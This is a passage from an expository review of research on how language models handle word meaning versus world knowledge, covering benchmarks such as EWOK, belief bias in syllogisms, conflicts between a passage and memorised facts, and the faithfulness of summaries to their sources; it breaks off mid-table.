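Comparing "guest" with "medication" always involves comparing two different words. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, avoided this by comparing the same statement after different contexts. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context, C₁, and right in the second, C₂. The first statement, T₁, is "The piano is right of Ali", and T₂ is "The piano is left of Ali". A model gets full marks if it meets two conditions:

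P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

The model gets half marks for meeting one condition. Both sides of each comparison contain the same statement, so the model gains nothing when a statement is common or plausible in itself.

The test has 4,374 items in 11 domains. Among 20 open models with between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters, the best scored 80%, compared with 95% for people and 50% for guessing. Models averaged 86% on social interactions, where people scored 100%, but only 62% on spatial relations, where people scored 96%. The differences between domains remained after the researchers controlled for word frequency and length. Changing only the names and objects in the items moved some models' scores by seven points. Many people also wrongly accepted that a bakery north of Chao is south of Chao once Chao turns around.

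Ivanova and colleagues count word meanings as knowledge of language, and physical properties and social conventions as knowledge of the world. Their items don't divide so easily. The following examples fill in some of their templates:

| Domain | Context | Statement that fits | What connects the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social properties | Ali can be depended upon. | Ali is trustworthy. | Near-synonyms |
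| Material properties | Ali can see through the jar. | The jar is transparent. | A definition |
| Social relations | Ali pays a salary to Chao. | Ali is Chao's boss. | The meaning of "boss", or how employment works |
| Physical interactions | Ali dropped the ball. | The ball is moving toward the ground. | Gravity, or the meaning of "drop" |
| Spatial relations | The crate is to the left of the desk. | The desk is to the right of the crate. | The meanings of "left" and "right" |

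Several of these items can be answered with a dictionary. That isn't a problem for the researchers' purpose, which was to test whether models can use basic concepts. But it complicates the common summary of such results, that models have mastered language but are weak on world knowledge. The models did worst on spatial relations, where some items require little more than knowing that "left" and "right" are opposites.

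These scores come from models from 2024 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to the systems people use in late 2026. Researchers also can't run the probability version of the test on many of the strongest systems, because the companies that own them don't release the probabilities. The translation test by Zouhar and colleagues covers newer systems, but it contains only sentences chosen for being hard, so it doesn't show how often those systems make mistakes in general.

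### Senses and paraphrases

Tests of word senses measure what models know about word meaning, which is supposedly separate from world knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence, a word in it and that word's WordNet definitions, and asked them to choose the definition that fit. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82.3 out of 100 without examples and 83.2 with a few. That was level with ConSeC, a program built for the task, but below a human expert who labelled part of the same data. On sentences from new sources, whose labelled answers could not have been in its training data, GPT-4o scored 84.3 and beat ConSeC.

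Some errors were clear mistakes. In a sentence about "five men and women" ringing bells, GPT-4o chose the sense of "man" that covers any human being, although "and women" rules it out. Other errors look more debatable. For "vulnerable countries have become more aggressive", GPT-4o chose the sense of "country" that means the people who live there, while the official answer was a politically organized body of people under one government. Few readers would say that GPT-4o had misunderstood the sentence. When models could explain a word's meaning freely, human judges accepted up to 98% of the explanations. Part of the shortfall on the multiple-choice task comes from WordNet's fine distinctions, over which the Senseval-2 annotators also disagreed.

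A model that knows what words mean should also score paraphrases similarly. Kauf and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". People's plausibility ratings for such pairs had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the correlations for the models' scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The models were much more consistent when active sentences were changed to passive ones, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.93. But a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are. Because "purchased" is rarer than "bought", a model may score the two sentences differently even if it has learned that the words mean the same.

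Xenia Ohmer, Elia Bruni and Dieuwke Hupkes used a fairer measure in *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024). They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in different wordings and languages and compared its answers. This comparison should not depend on word frequency in the same way. The answers varied too much for the researchers to conclude that the model understood the questions consistently. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so this is evidence about an early chatbot.

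### Directions inside a model

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer represents the token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space. If two kinds of sentences tend to lie on different sides of that space, the model represents a difference between them, whether or not its output probabilities show it.

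Lepori and colleagues looked for differences in how language models represent sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the representation of a sentence in one category from that of its counterpart in the other, and averaged the results to get a single direction. They tested these directions on other researchers' sentence pairs by checking which sentence in each pair lay further along the direction. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions sorted sentences as well as sentence probability did, or much better. This was also true of misleading pairs, such as those in which one sentence contains a related but inanimate noun and the other contains a noun for an unrelated person.

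In one test, people judged whether something could happen to "someone". Lepori and colleagues predicted the share who would answer "possible", using either the directions or the sentence probabilities from Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters:

| Someone is about to ... | Predicted from directions | Predicted from probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
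| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The model's probabilities barely distinguish a road from a cloud, although the same model contains the information needed to do so. Below-chance scores on sentences about medications that discover cures are therefore weaker evidence of what a model has learned than they seem.

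The directions for inconceivable events came from sentences with an abstract noun in the wrong place, such as one about baking a cake inside a sigh. In the larger models, they also identified sentences about lifeless things that act like people, which suggests that these models represent mismatched words more generally. The researchers supplied the categories, so the result shows that the models represent differences corresponding to them, not that the models divide events into four kinds. Sentences spread out along each direction, and people disagreed about the ones in between.

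### Grammar separated from plausibility

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, applied nearly the same method to grammar. They subtracted the average representation of ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, and used the resulting direction to set a boundary for classifying new sentences. They fitted the direction to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences, each covering a different grammatical contrast. It worked on 13% of the sets in the smallest of 25 models and on 94% in the largest, Qwen3-14B.

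They then tried to explain the result away. To see whether the direction merely tracked probability, they fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should have ruined it. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points at most. To see whether it tracked strangeness in general, they tested it on sentences that violate selectional restrictions, some grammatical and some not. It separated these almost as well as ordinary sentences, with an average loss of about one point. Finally, they calculated directions θ for grammar and φ for properties such as plausibility and truth, and removed from θ whatever it shared with φ:

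θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ

The remaining direction sorted grammatical from ungrammatical sentences about as well as before. When they instead removed what θ shared with other grammar directions, what remained could no longer tell the two apart.

So these models represent grammar partly separately from whether a sentence makes sense, a distinction Chomsky illustrated with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical nonsense. The separation is far from clean, since even in five of the strongest models, directions that passed the test classified only about two-thirds of English sentences correctly, where guessing would get half. The experiment also doesn't separate word meaning from facts, because selectional restrictions and plausibility are both on the opposite side of the boundary from grammar.

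### Wings and passengers

Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested a distinction closer to that boundary. Airplanes have wings and airplanes have passengers, but only having wings seems to be part of being an airplane. Psychologists call the first connection **principled** and the second **statistical**. Because "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same grammar, some have argued that people can't learn the difference by association and must be born sensitive to it.

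Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan had 84 people rate 208 such statements from −3 (false) to 3 (true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" averaged 2.6. The same change in wording lowered the rating for "Airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6. The difference between principled and statistical statements remained when the researchers controlled for prevalence, meaning how likely people thought members of the category were to have the property.

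In six early models, including BERT and GPT-2, the word for a thing was more similar to its principled properties than to its statistical ones, but nearly all of this difference disappeared after adjusting for prevalence. These models had learned mainly which things and properties occur together. After the adjustment, GPT-3.5's ratings still showed a faint difference, and GPT-4's showed a strong one.

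This comparison between generations is flawed because the researchers measured the six early models by the similarity of their representations but asked the two later ones for ratings. GPT-4 had also had further training to answer questions, and OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, which may have included papers on this very distinction. The result still casts doubt on the claim that nobody could learn the difference from language, since GPT-4 gave its ratings without being shown any airplanes. But it doesn't establish the dictionary view, because principled properties resemble Putnam's stereotypes, such as the yellow peel of lemons, more than definitions.

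### Whether form can teach meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that experiments like these can't show that a model has learned meaning from text. They used "form" for whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between form and what people intend to communicate, which concerns things outside language. They argued that a learner that sees only form has no way to work out what people intend to communicate.

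In their best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and answers one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to suggest, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

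Bender and Koller's octopus argument has held up poorly as a prediction about what text-trained systems could do, since any current chatbot will offer advice on fending off a bear with sticks. People have written a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two islanders to listen to. Bender and Koller can reply that a useful answer isn't the same as a meaningful one, because the reader supplies the meaning. This reply protects the argument but makes it hard to say what a model could do that would count against it. They also allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training included more than form. Many recent models train on images and on the results of running programs, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly.

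In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, as "buy" does from its relations to "sell", "pay" and "own". Whether a model has such concepts then depends on how its internal states are related to one another, which cannot be inferred from the fact that it learned by predicting words. If they are right, the studies of directions inside models are evidence about meaning, whereas Bender and Koller would count them as evidence about form.

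A word's role can't be its whole meaning, since "elm" and "beech" had the same role for Putnam but applied to different trees. But Putnam relied on other speakers to tell the trees apart, so the octopus's ignorance of bears doesn't by itself show that its word "bear" refers to nothing. Philosophers dispute whether a model trained on those speakers' writing can rely on them in the same way.

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues proposed a different division in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). **Formal competence** is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, and **functional competence** is the ability to use language in the world, which takes reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of facts. They support the division with evidence from brain research. For example, some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still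 do arithmetic. Kauf and colleagues use the same division when they say that language models have essentially mastered formal competence.

Subject–verb agreement and planning a journey clearly fall on opposite sides of the division, but selectional restrictions are harder to place. Models learn to detect violations of them early in training, as they do with grammar. In Li and Kim's experiments, however, a direction in the models' internal representations that marks bad grammar mostly fails to pick out these violations.

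## Testing whether a model reads the text or recalls facts

A language model can answer an inference question, sometimes correctly, without using the premise. Suppose the premise is "Dutch trains are crowded" and the hypothesis is "Dutch trains are yellow". A model that learned in training that Dutch trains are yellow may answer that the hypothesis follows, although the premise doesn't mention colour. The 2007 tutorial on textual entailment ruled out such answers by requiring that a hypothesis not follow from background knowledge alone. A test of whether a model follows this rule needs pairs in which the premise supports a false hypothesis or fails to support a true one.

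A model's **parametric knowledge** is the set of facts it can produce from training, without finding them in the text it is given. The name comes from the parameters that store these facts.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Crossing support with truth gives four kinds of pair, or cells. For each cell, the table gives an example and the share of pairs that each of two models labels "follows". These shares are invented.

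| Premise | Hypothesis | Supported? | True? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch trains are yellow and crowded | Dutch trains are yellow | Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Dutch trains are white and crowded | Dutch trains are white | Yes | No | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Dutch trains are crowded | Dutch trains are yellow | No | Yes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dutch trains are crowded | Dutch trains are white | No | No | 0.05 | 0.20 |

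"Follows" is the right label only in the top two rows. Model A therefore gets 95%, 70%, 60% and 95% of the four kinds right, and Model B gets 80% of each. Both average 80%. The effect of support is the average "follows" rate for supported hypotheses minus the average for unsupported ones, and the effect of truth is the same calculation for true and false hypotheses. For Model A:

Effect of support = (0.95 + 0.70)/2 − (0.40 + 0.05)/2 = 0.60

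Effect of truth = (0.95 + 0.40)/2 − (0.70 + 0.05)/2 = 0.30

Model B has the same effect of support as Model A but no effect of truth. When the four cells are the same size, accuracy depends only on the effect of support, so accuracy alone can't show that Model A also responds to facts it already had.

Unbalanced tests are worse. On a test with only the first and last rows, Model A scores 95% and Model B 80%, so the worse reader gets the higher score. A test writer can easily produce such a test by copying the supported hypotheses from reliable texts and making up the rest. On the two middle rows, Model A would get 65% and Model B would still get 80%.

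### Random premises about George Bush

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B behaved like Model A. They tested the models on pairs of a premise, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", and a hypothesis, such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas", where the verb phrase determines whether the premise supports the hypothesis. They asked each model whether the hypothesis by itself was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, such as "resided in", so that the premise hardly ever supported the hypothesis.

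The models still sometimes answered that the hypothesis followed, and they were about twice as likely to do so if they had rated it true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). McKenna and colleagues called this **attestation bias**, because the training text probably attests the hypothesis. LLaMA and PaLM had been trained only to predict text, so the bias must arise during that training. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts it with the clues that people introduced when they wrote the SNLI dataset, which let a classifier guess the labels from the hypothesis alone.

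To measure the effect on performance, McKenna and colleagues divided the original pairs into those where the model's truth rating suggested the right label and those where it suggested the wrong one. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The outer and middle rows of the table above show the same kind of gap.

A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail their hypotheses, so some of the apparent errors were correct answers. The dataset also phrases its task as "Given [premise], is it true that [hypothesis]?", which one could take as a question about the hypothesis alone. But the prompts included four worked examples with explanations, and telling the models to ignore what they knew made little difference, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

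### Belief bias in logic problems

People make a similar mistake with **syllogisms**, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Suppose that all students read and that some readers write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write them might all be non-students. Many people accept this argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept that some students are professors because all students read and some readers are professors. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted about 90% of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. Psychologists call this tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable **belief bias**.

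Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new problems of this kind to people and to models that included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. Their main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In a simpler task, they completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then ...", and the believability of the right completion made no significant difference to accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy. The word "if" may also have helped, since it presents the false statement as a supposition.

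More recent models differ widely in belief bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as accuracy on problems where validity and believability agree, minus accuracy on problems where the two conflict.

| Model | Agree | Conflict | Reported bias | Bias expected from answer habits alone |
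|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 | less than 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 | less than 1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

The last column is calculated from the study's figures and doesn't appear in the study itself. Poddar and colleagues also wrote versions of their syllogisms with made-up words, such as "All blargs are zimons", and counted nearly all of these as unbelievable. As a result, the four groups are very unequal in size. The totals they report imply 18 valid and believable problems, 58 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 64 invalid and unbelievable. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 78% on the problems where validity and believability agree and 26% on the others. This gap would look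 like a large belief bias, even though the program ignores the problems.

Qwen3-Next Thinking, trained to reason at length before answering, rejected nearly all the invalid arguments but accepted only 43% of the valid ones. Its tendency to answer "invalid" explains all of its reported bias. Gemma tended to accept too many arguments, and adjusting for this shows a bias of about 11 points towards believable conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B had near-perfect scores without any such adjustment. By 2025, the strongest models showed almost no belief bias on short syllogisms.

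### Scoring the four cells

A 2026 contest in the annual SemEval series used a dataset of 960 syllogisms, divided equally among the four combinations of validity and plausibility (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). One training item reads, in simplified form, "Not all canines are fish. No fish are mammals. Therefore, every canine is a mammal." The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid.

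The organisers wanted one score that rewards accuracy and penalizes bias. They calculate a **content effect** from the differences in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments and between valid and invalid ones. As Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report, the score is then

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

In the invented example, Model A's four accuracies are 95, 70, 60 and 95, which average 80. They differ by 25 or 35 points along each side of the table, so the content effect is 30 and the score is 80/(1 + ln 31) ≈ 18. Model B has the same average accuracy but no content effect, so its score is 80.

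The score works less well on a real test, because even an unbiased model will usually show some content effect by chance. Kartáč and colleagues, who took part in the contest, showed that an unbiased model with accuracy *a* and N items per cell will on average have a measured content effect of about 200√(a(1 − a)/πN). The English test had 191 items, or roughly 48 per cell, so Model B would show a content effect of about 6.5 points. That would cut its score from 80 to about 27, not far above Model A's 18. In a simulation, only four of the submissions to the English contest had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased model would show.

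The formula also counts caution as bias. A model with "follows" rates of 0.60, 0.60, 0 and 0 is 80% accurate, and truth has no effect on its answers, but it accepts too few valid arguments. Its content effect is still 20, and its score is about 20. It would be clearer to report the effect of support, the effect of truth and the model's overall tendency to answer "follows" separately, each with a margin of error.

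Word meaning affects results even on this test of pure form. One premise was "It is not true that any flower is a plant." Kartáč and colleagues' system interpreted this as "not every flower is a plant", but under the contest's Aristotelian logic it means that no flower is a plant. The system made 21 errors on 500 practice items. Kartáč and colleagues attributed ten of them to wrong official labels and nine to differences in interpretation like this one.

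Their system avoids belief bias by having a small language model translate each sentence separately into logical notation and a theorem prover judge whether the argument is valid. On practice data this gave an accuracy of 96% and a content effect of 2.3, while the same model answering directly got 84% with a content effect of 14.7. Syllogisms suit this method because they lose little meaning when translated into logic, unlike the news sentences that Bos and Markert gave their theorem prover.

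Others have looked for the source of the bias inside models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) finds that the relation between a model's representations of validity and plausibility predicts the size of its content effect. Separating the two representations reduced the effect and improved accuracy. This is better evidence than behaviour alone that the models were confusing the two judgments, and not just answering hastily.

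### When the passage contradicts what the model learned

In question answering, researchers can fill the "supported but false" cell by changing a fact in a passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, did this automatically. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". Asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany". They calculated a memorization ratio:

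M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The memorization ratio is p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. If a model gave the original answer for 20 of 100 altered passages, the substitute for 50 and something else for 30, the ratio would be 20/70, or about 0.29. The main model tested was T5, a Google model from before the chatbot era, which was trained further on sets of questions with passages. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set and up to 75% after training on another. Larger versions had higher memorization ratios.

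This result depended heavily on training. The researchers had trained T5 with one retrieved passage per question. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets for a system that learned from many passages at once. The ratio is also hard to interpret by itself. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio doesn't show that a model prefers the passage to its memory if it never knew the original answer. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right with the original passage, but it could have got them right by reading the passage rather than recalling the answers.

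Current chatbots mostly do the opposite. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer about 98% of the time. Without the sentence, the models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases it didn't contradict a fact they knew. But in a version that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it still switched to the false one for 98% of the questions it had got right.

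The models resisted more if they had already answered in an earlier turn of the conversation. In that case, GPT-5.5 switched 84% of the time overall and 71% for the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers. How well known a fact is may matter less than how often it changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change or are in dispute. That is unfortunate, because a document is most likely to be more up to date than the model on those facts. Jeripity Venkata found that a subject's popularity mattered and the number of edits to its Wikidata entry did not, but the questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

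The instruction mattered far more than either. Jeripity Venkata asked the models 100 of the questions twice with the same false sentence, telling them once to use only the document and once to use their own knowledge.

| Model | False answers when told to use only the document | False answers when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
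| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

All five models can evidently read the sentence, and at least the top three can ignore it. A test that only puts a passage before a question mainly measures whether a model treats the question as being about the passage or about the world. "Taiwan" is the correct answer if the question is what the passage says, but not if it is whom the US fought.

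A model could avoid this dilemma by pointing out the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested this in November with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI and Google had released newer models by then, but this is still among the most recent evidence. For their own test, they chose questions on psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage, then added a passage arguing for a wrong answer. The models usually adopted the passage's answer. Across this test and two older ones, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Claude mentioned it more often in its answers than in its written reasoning. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek did the opposite, so a user who sees only their answers would often not learn of it.

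The models objected less often to false passages that were more plausible. In tasks such as drafting a leaflet, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible passages and about a quarter of the most plausible. The models themselves rated the plausibility, so this is partly because models object to what they find implausible. Still, it explains why tests with openly absurd passages overestimate how often models flag false ones.

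Tests like these leave half of the four-cell table empty. A model that agreed with every passage would get a perfect score on a test of whether it follows altered facts, and the test would not show that it also supplies answers when the passage has none. Some benchmarks check for this. *Thomson* (2026) describes 2,400 questions that the passage doesn't answer in FaithEval, one of the two older tests that Luo and colleagues used. In one, the passage gives 2009 figures for people who drive alone but only 2015 figures for people who share cars, and the question is which group was larger in 2009. The right answer is "unknown". A model also needs to notice what a source leaves out when it writes a summary or report from it.

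Training can also improve a model's answers while making them depend less on the source text. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) reports this effect in on-policy distillation, in which a smaller model makes its own attempts and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. The paper measures accuracy on the original document separately from how the model responds when someone changes the crucial evidence. A benchmark of ordinary documents would detect the improved answers but not their weaker dependence on the text.

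### What each kind of test disturbs

Each way of separating reading from recall changes something else as well.

**Altered facts** keep the words and grammar but change what the passage claims. The reader must be willing to suppose something false, which an instruction, the word "if" or a story can encourage. Nieuwland and Van Berkum's listeners accepted that a peanut was in love after hearing a few sentences about it. Alteration can also make a text odd. One passage altered by Longpre and colleagues' program put the fashion designer Mary Quant in charge of the gates of heaven. Human judges found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

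*PRAGWORLD*, by Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, alters conversations by changing details such as who left the oranges in the garage, and in some cases by adding things that defy common sense, such as a birthday cake that changes colour when someone claps. It counts a model as robust on a conversation only if the model answers correctly about the original and every altered version. GPT-3.5 was right on 71% of the originals but robust on only 43%. It also got 71% of the altered versions right, so the drop need not indicate shallow reading. Any model that is right 71% of the time will be right on several versions in a row much less often, whatever the versions contain.

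**Invented entities**, like the companies in the FraCaS problems, prevent a model from relying on facts it has learned about a name. McKenna and colleagues used placeholders, turning "India exports tons of rice" into "location X exports tons of food Y". The share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized fell from 92% to 76% with placeholders and to 55% with random well-known names, although neither change affects whether the inference is valid. Random rare names lowered this share less than random famous ones, which suggests that what the model had learned about the famous ones interfered. But part of the drop may come from the strangeness of sentences such as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith".

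Models can still use shortcuts when names are replaced with placeholders. In the random-premise test with placeholders, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment if the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. Rare words tend to be more specific, as "sprint" is more specific than "run", so frequency is a fair guide to which way an entailment goes, but relying on it is still a shortcut. Placeholders also remove information that some inferences need. Once "location X" replaces "Tauranga", a reader can no longer infer that Phil Rudd is from New Zealand.

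**Made-up words** go further, because they remove lexical meaning along with the facts. "All blargs are zimons; all glorps are blargs; therefore all glorps are zimons" tests whether a reader understands "all" and the form of the argument. It can't test whether the reader knows that someone who bought a thing owns it. Nonsense arguments aren't a neutral baseline either. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, people and models leaned slightly towards calling them valid, and GPT-3.5 leaned that way strongly, whatever the logic. Defining "blarg" in the passage would add another premise to read, but it wouldn't test what the model already knows about a word.

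**Asking without the passage** tests what a model already knows without altering the text. McKenna and colleagues used this method to find which hypotheses a model already rated true, and Luo and colleagues used it to confirm that the model had knowledge for the false passage to contradict. Sorting items by what the model knows is better than sorting them by what is true, since a model can't be misled by a fact it never learned. But if a model gives the same right answer with and without the passage, the comparison doesn't show whether it used the passage when it had one. Settling that requires one of the other three methods.

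None of these tests can remove all parametric knowledge, because a model's knowledge of English is parametric too. Jeripity Venkata's instruction to use only the document included the words "Do not use any prior knowledge", and a model that obeyed literally could not read the document. The instruction means that the model should use what it knows about words but not what it knows about the world. That is easy to follow when the fact in question is who directed a film. It is harder for "Kim is pregnant" and "Kim is not a man", or for a van outside a bakery and a driver who can presumably drive. A test writer has to decide which row of the table such a pair belongs in before anyone can say whether the model read the premise or went beyond it.

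## Deciding whether an answer is supported by its source

Anyone who grades a summary, a chatbot's cited answer or a fact check has to classify pairs of texts, as the test writer does. Suppose an article says "The firm is based in Lyon" and its summary says "The firm is French." Most readers would accept the summary, but a strict grader could object that the article never mentions France.

A source **supports** a claim if a reader is entitled to draw that claim from it. Researchers who study summaries call a summary **faithful** if its source supports everything in it, and those who study cited answers call a supported claim **attributable** to the source. A faithful summary or an attributable claim can still be false. For example, an article that says a firm is based in Lyon supports that claim even if the firm moved to Geneva last year.

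Inferring that a firm is French because it is based in Lyon relies on the fact that Lyon is in France and the assumption that a firm based in France is a French firm. That assumption depends partly on what "French" means when applied to companies. A firm with its head office in Lyon could belong to a Swiss group or have its registered seat in Luxembourg.

### Common sense without world knowledge

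*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 185,445 claims for testing programs that check facts against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote the claims by rewording or altering Wikipedia sentences. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia.

The labellers were told to use common-sense reasoning but "avoid applying your own world-knowledge". If a sentence was not enough, they ticked another Wikipedia sentence, usually from a linked page, that supplied the missing information. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs one sentence that puts the riots in Los Angeles County and another that says that county is the most populous in the country. Thorne and colleagues called the store of extra sentences a "dictionary", although the sentences came from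 an encyclopedia. For the Lyon pair, a labeller would tick a sentence saying that Lyon is in France and label the pair "supported". The added fact would then be on record.

The claim writers had more freedom than the labellers because they could use their own knowledge when altering a claim. One of the examples they were given changes a tour of the UK to a visit to London, with the explanation that London is in the UK. This is the same kind of inference as in the Lyon example, and a labeller would have needed a sentence from Wikipedia to make it.

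Nationality caused trouble in FEVER too. The sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" seems to refute "Shakira is Canadian". Thorne and colleagues advised against that label because a person can have two citizenships, and they added that annotators' world knowledge should not be a factor. But knowing that people can have two citizenships is itself world knowledge, so the rule in practice was to be cautious rather than to do without world knowledge. Annotators also agreed on conventions of their own, such as counting someone who won five Academy Awards as having won three. In the 2009 textual entailment challenge, by contrast, 30 deaths did not entail 27.

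Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a simpler test for text that a program has written from a source. Raters ask whether it is accurate to say "According to the source, ..." followed by the claim. They first restate the claim so that it makes sense alone, turning "he was 25 years old" into a sentence that names George Harrison and the album. They ignore whether the source is right, and one unsupported detail fails the whole answer. If a source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, an answer that says "late 1904" fails.

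"According to the article, the firm is French" sounds acceptable, but the instructions give reasons both for and against accepting it. Raters should assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, which counts against "French". They should also ask, as a journalist would, whether the source's author would agree with the interpretation, and the writer of the Lyon sentence probably would. Rashkin and colleagues list a similar case as difficult. A source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is easy, but a rater must know that these three films make up the trilogy.

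### Additions that are true

A summary can misrepresent its source or add information that the source doesn't contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. For each of 500 BBC articles, three annotators read one-sentence summaries written by four programs and by the journalist. Depending on the program, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained something that the article didn't support, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries. Most of these were additions. For instance, one article about a London mayoral election didn't give the year, but the journalist's summary supplied "2016".

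Maynez and colleagues did not count anything that could be inferred from the article as a hallucination, so whether "French" is a hallucination depends on whether it can be inferred from "Lyon". The Lyon summary passes either way, because they accepted true additions that improve the summary.

Their distinction between addition and misrepresentation is less clear for true statements. In one of their examples, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without saying that he holds it. They class a journalist's "President Obama" as misrepresentation because its parts come from the article. By that reasoning, "French" would be an addition if the article never mentioned France, and a misrepresentation if it mentioned France in some other connection.

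How often additions are true depends on how one counts. For the best program, Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% were false. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used articles from the same collection and examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries:

| Kind of item | Number | Share |
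|---|---|---|
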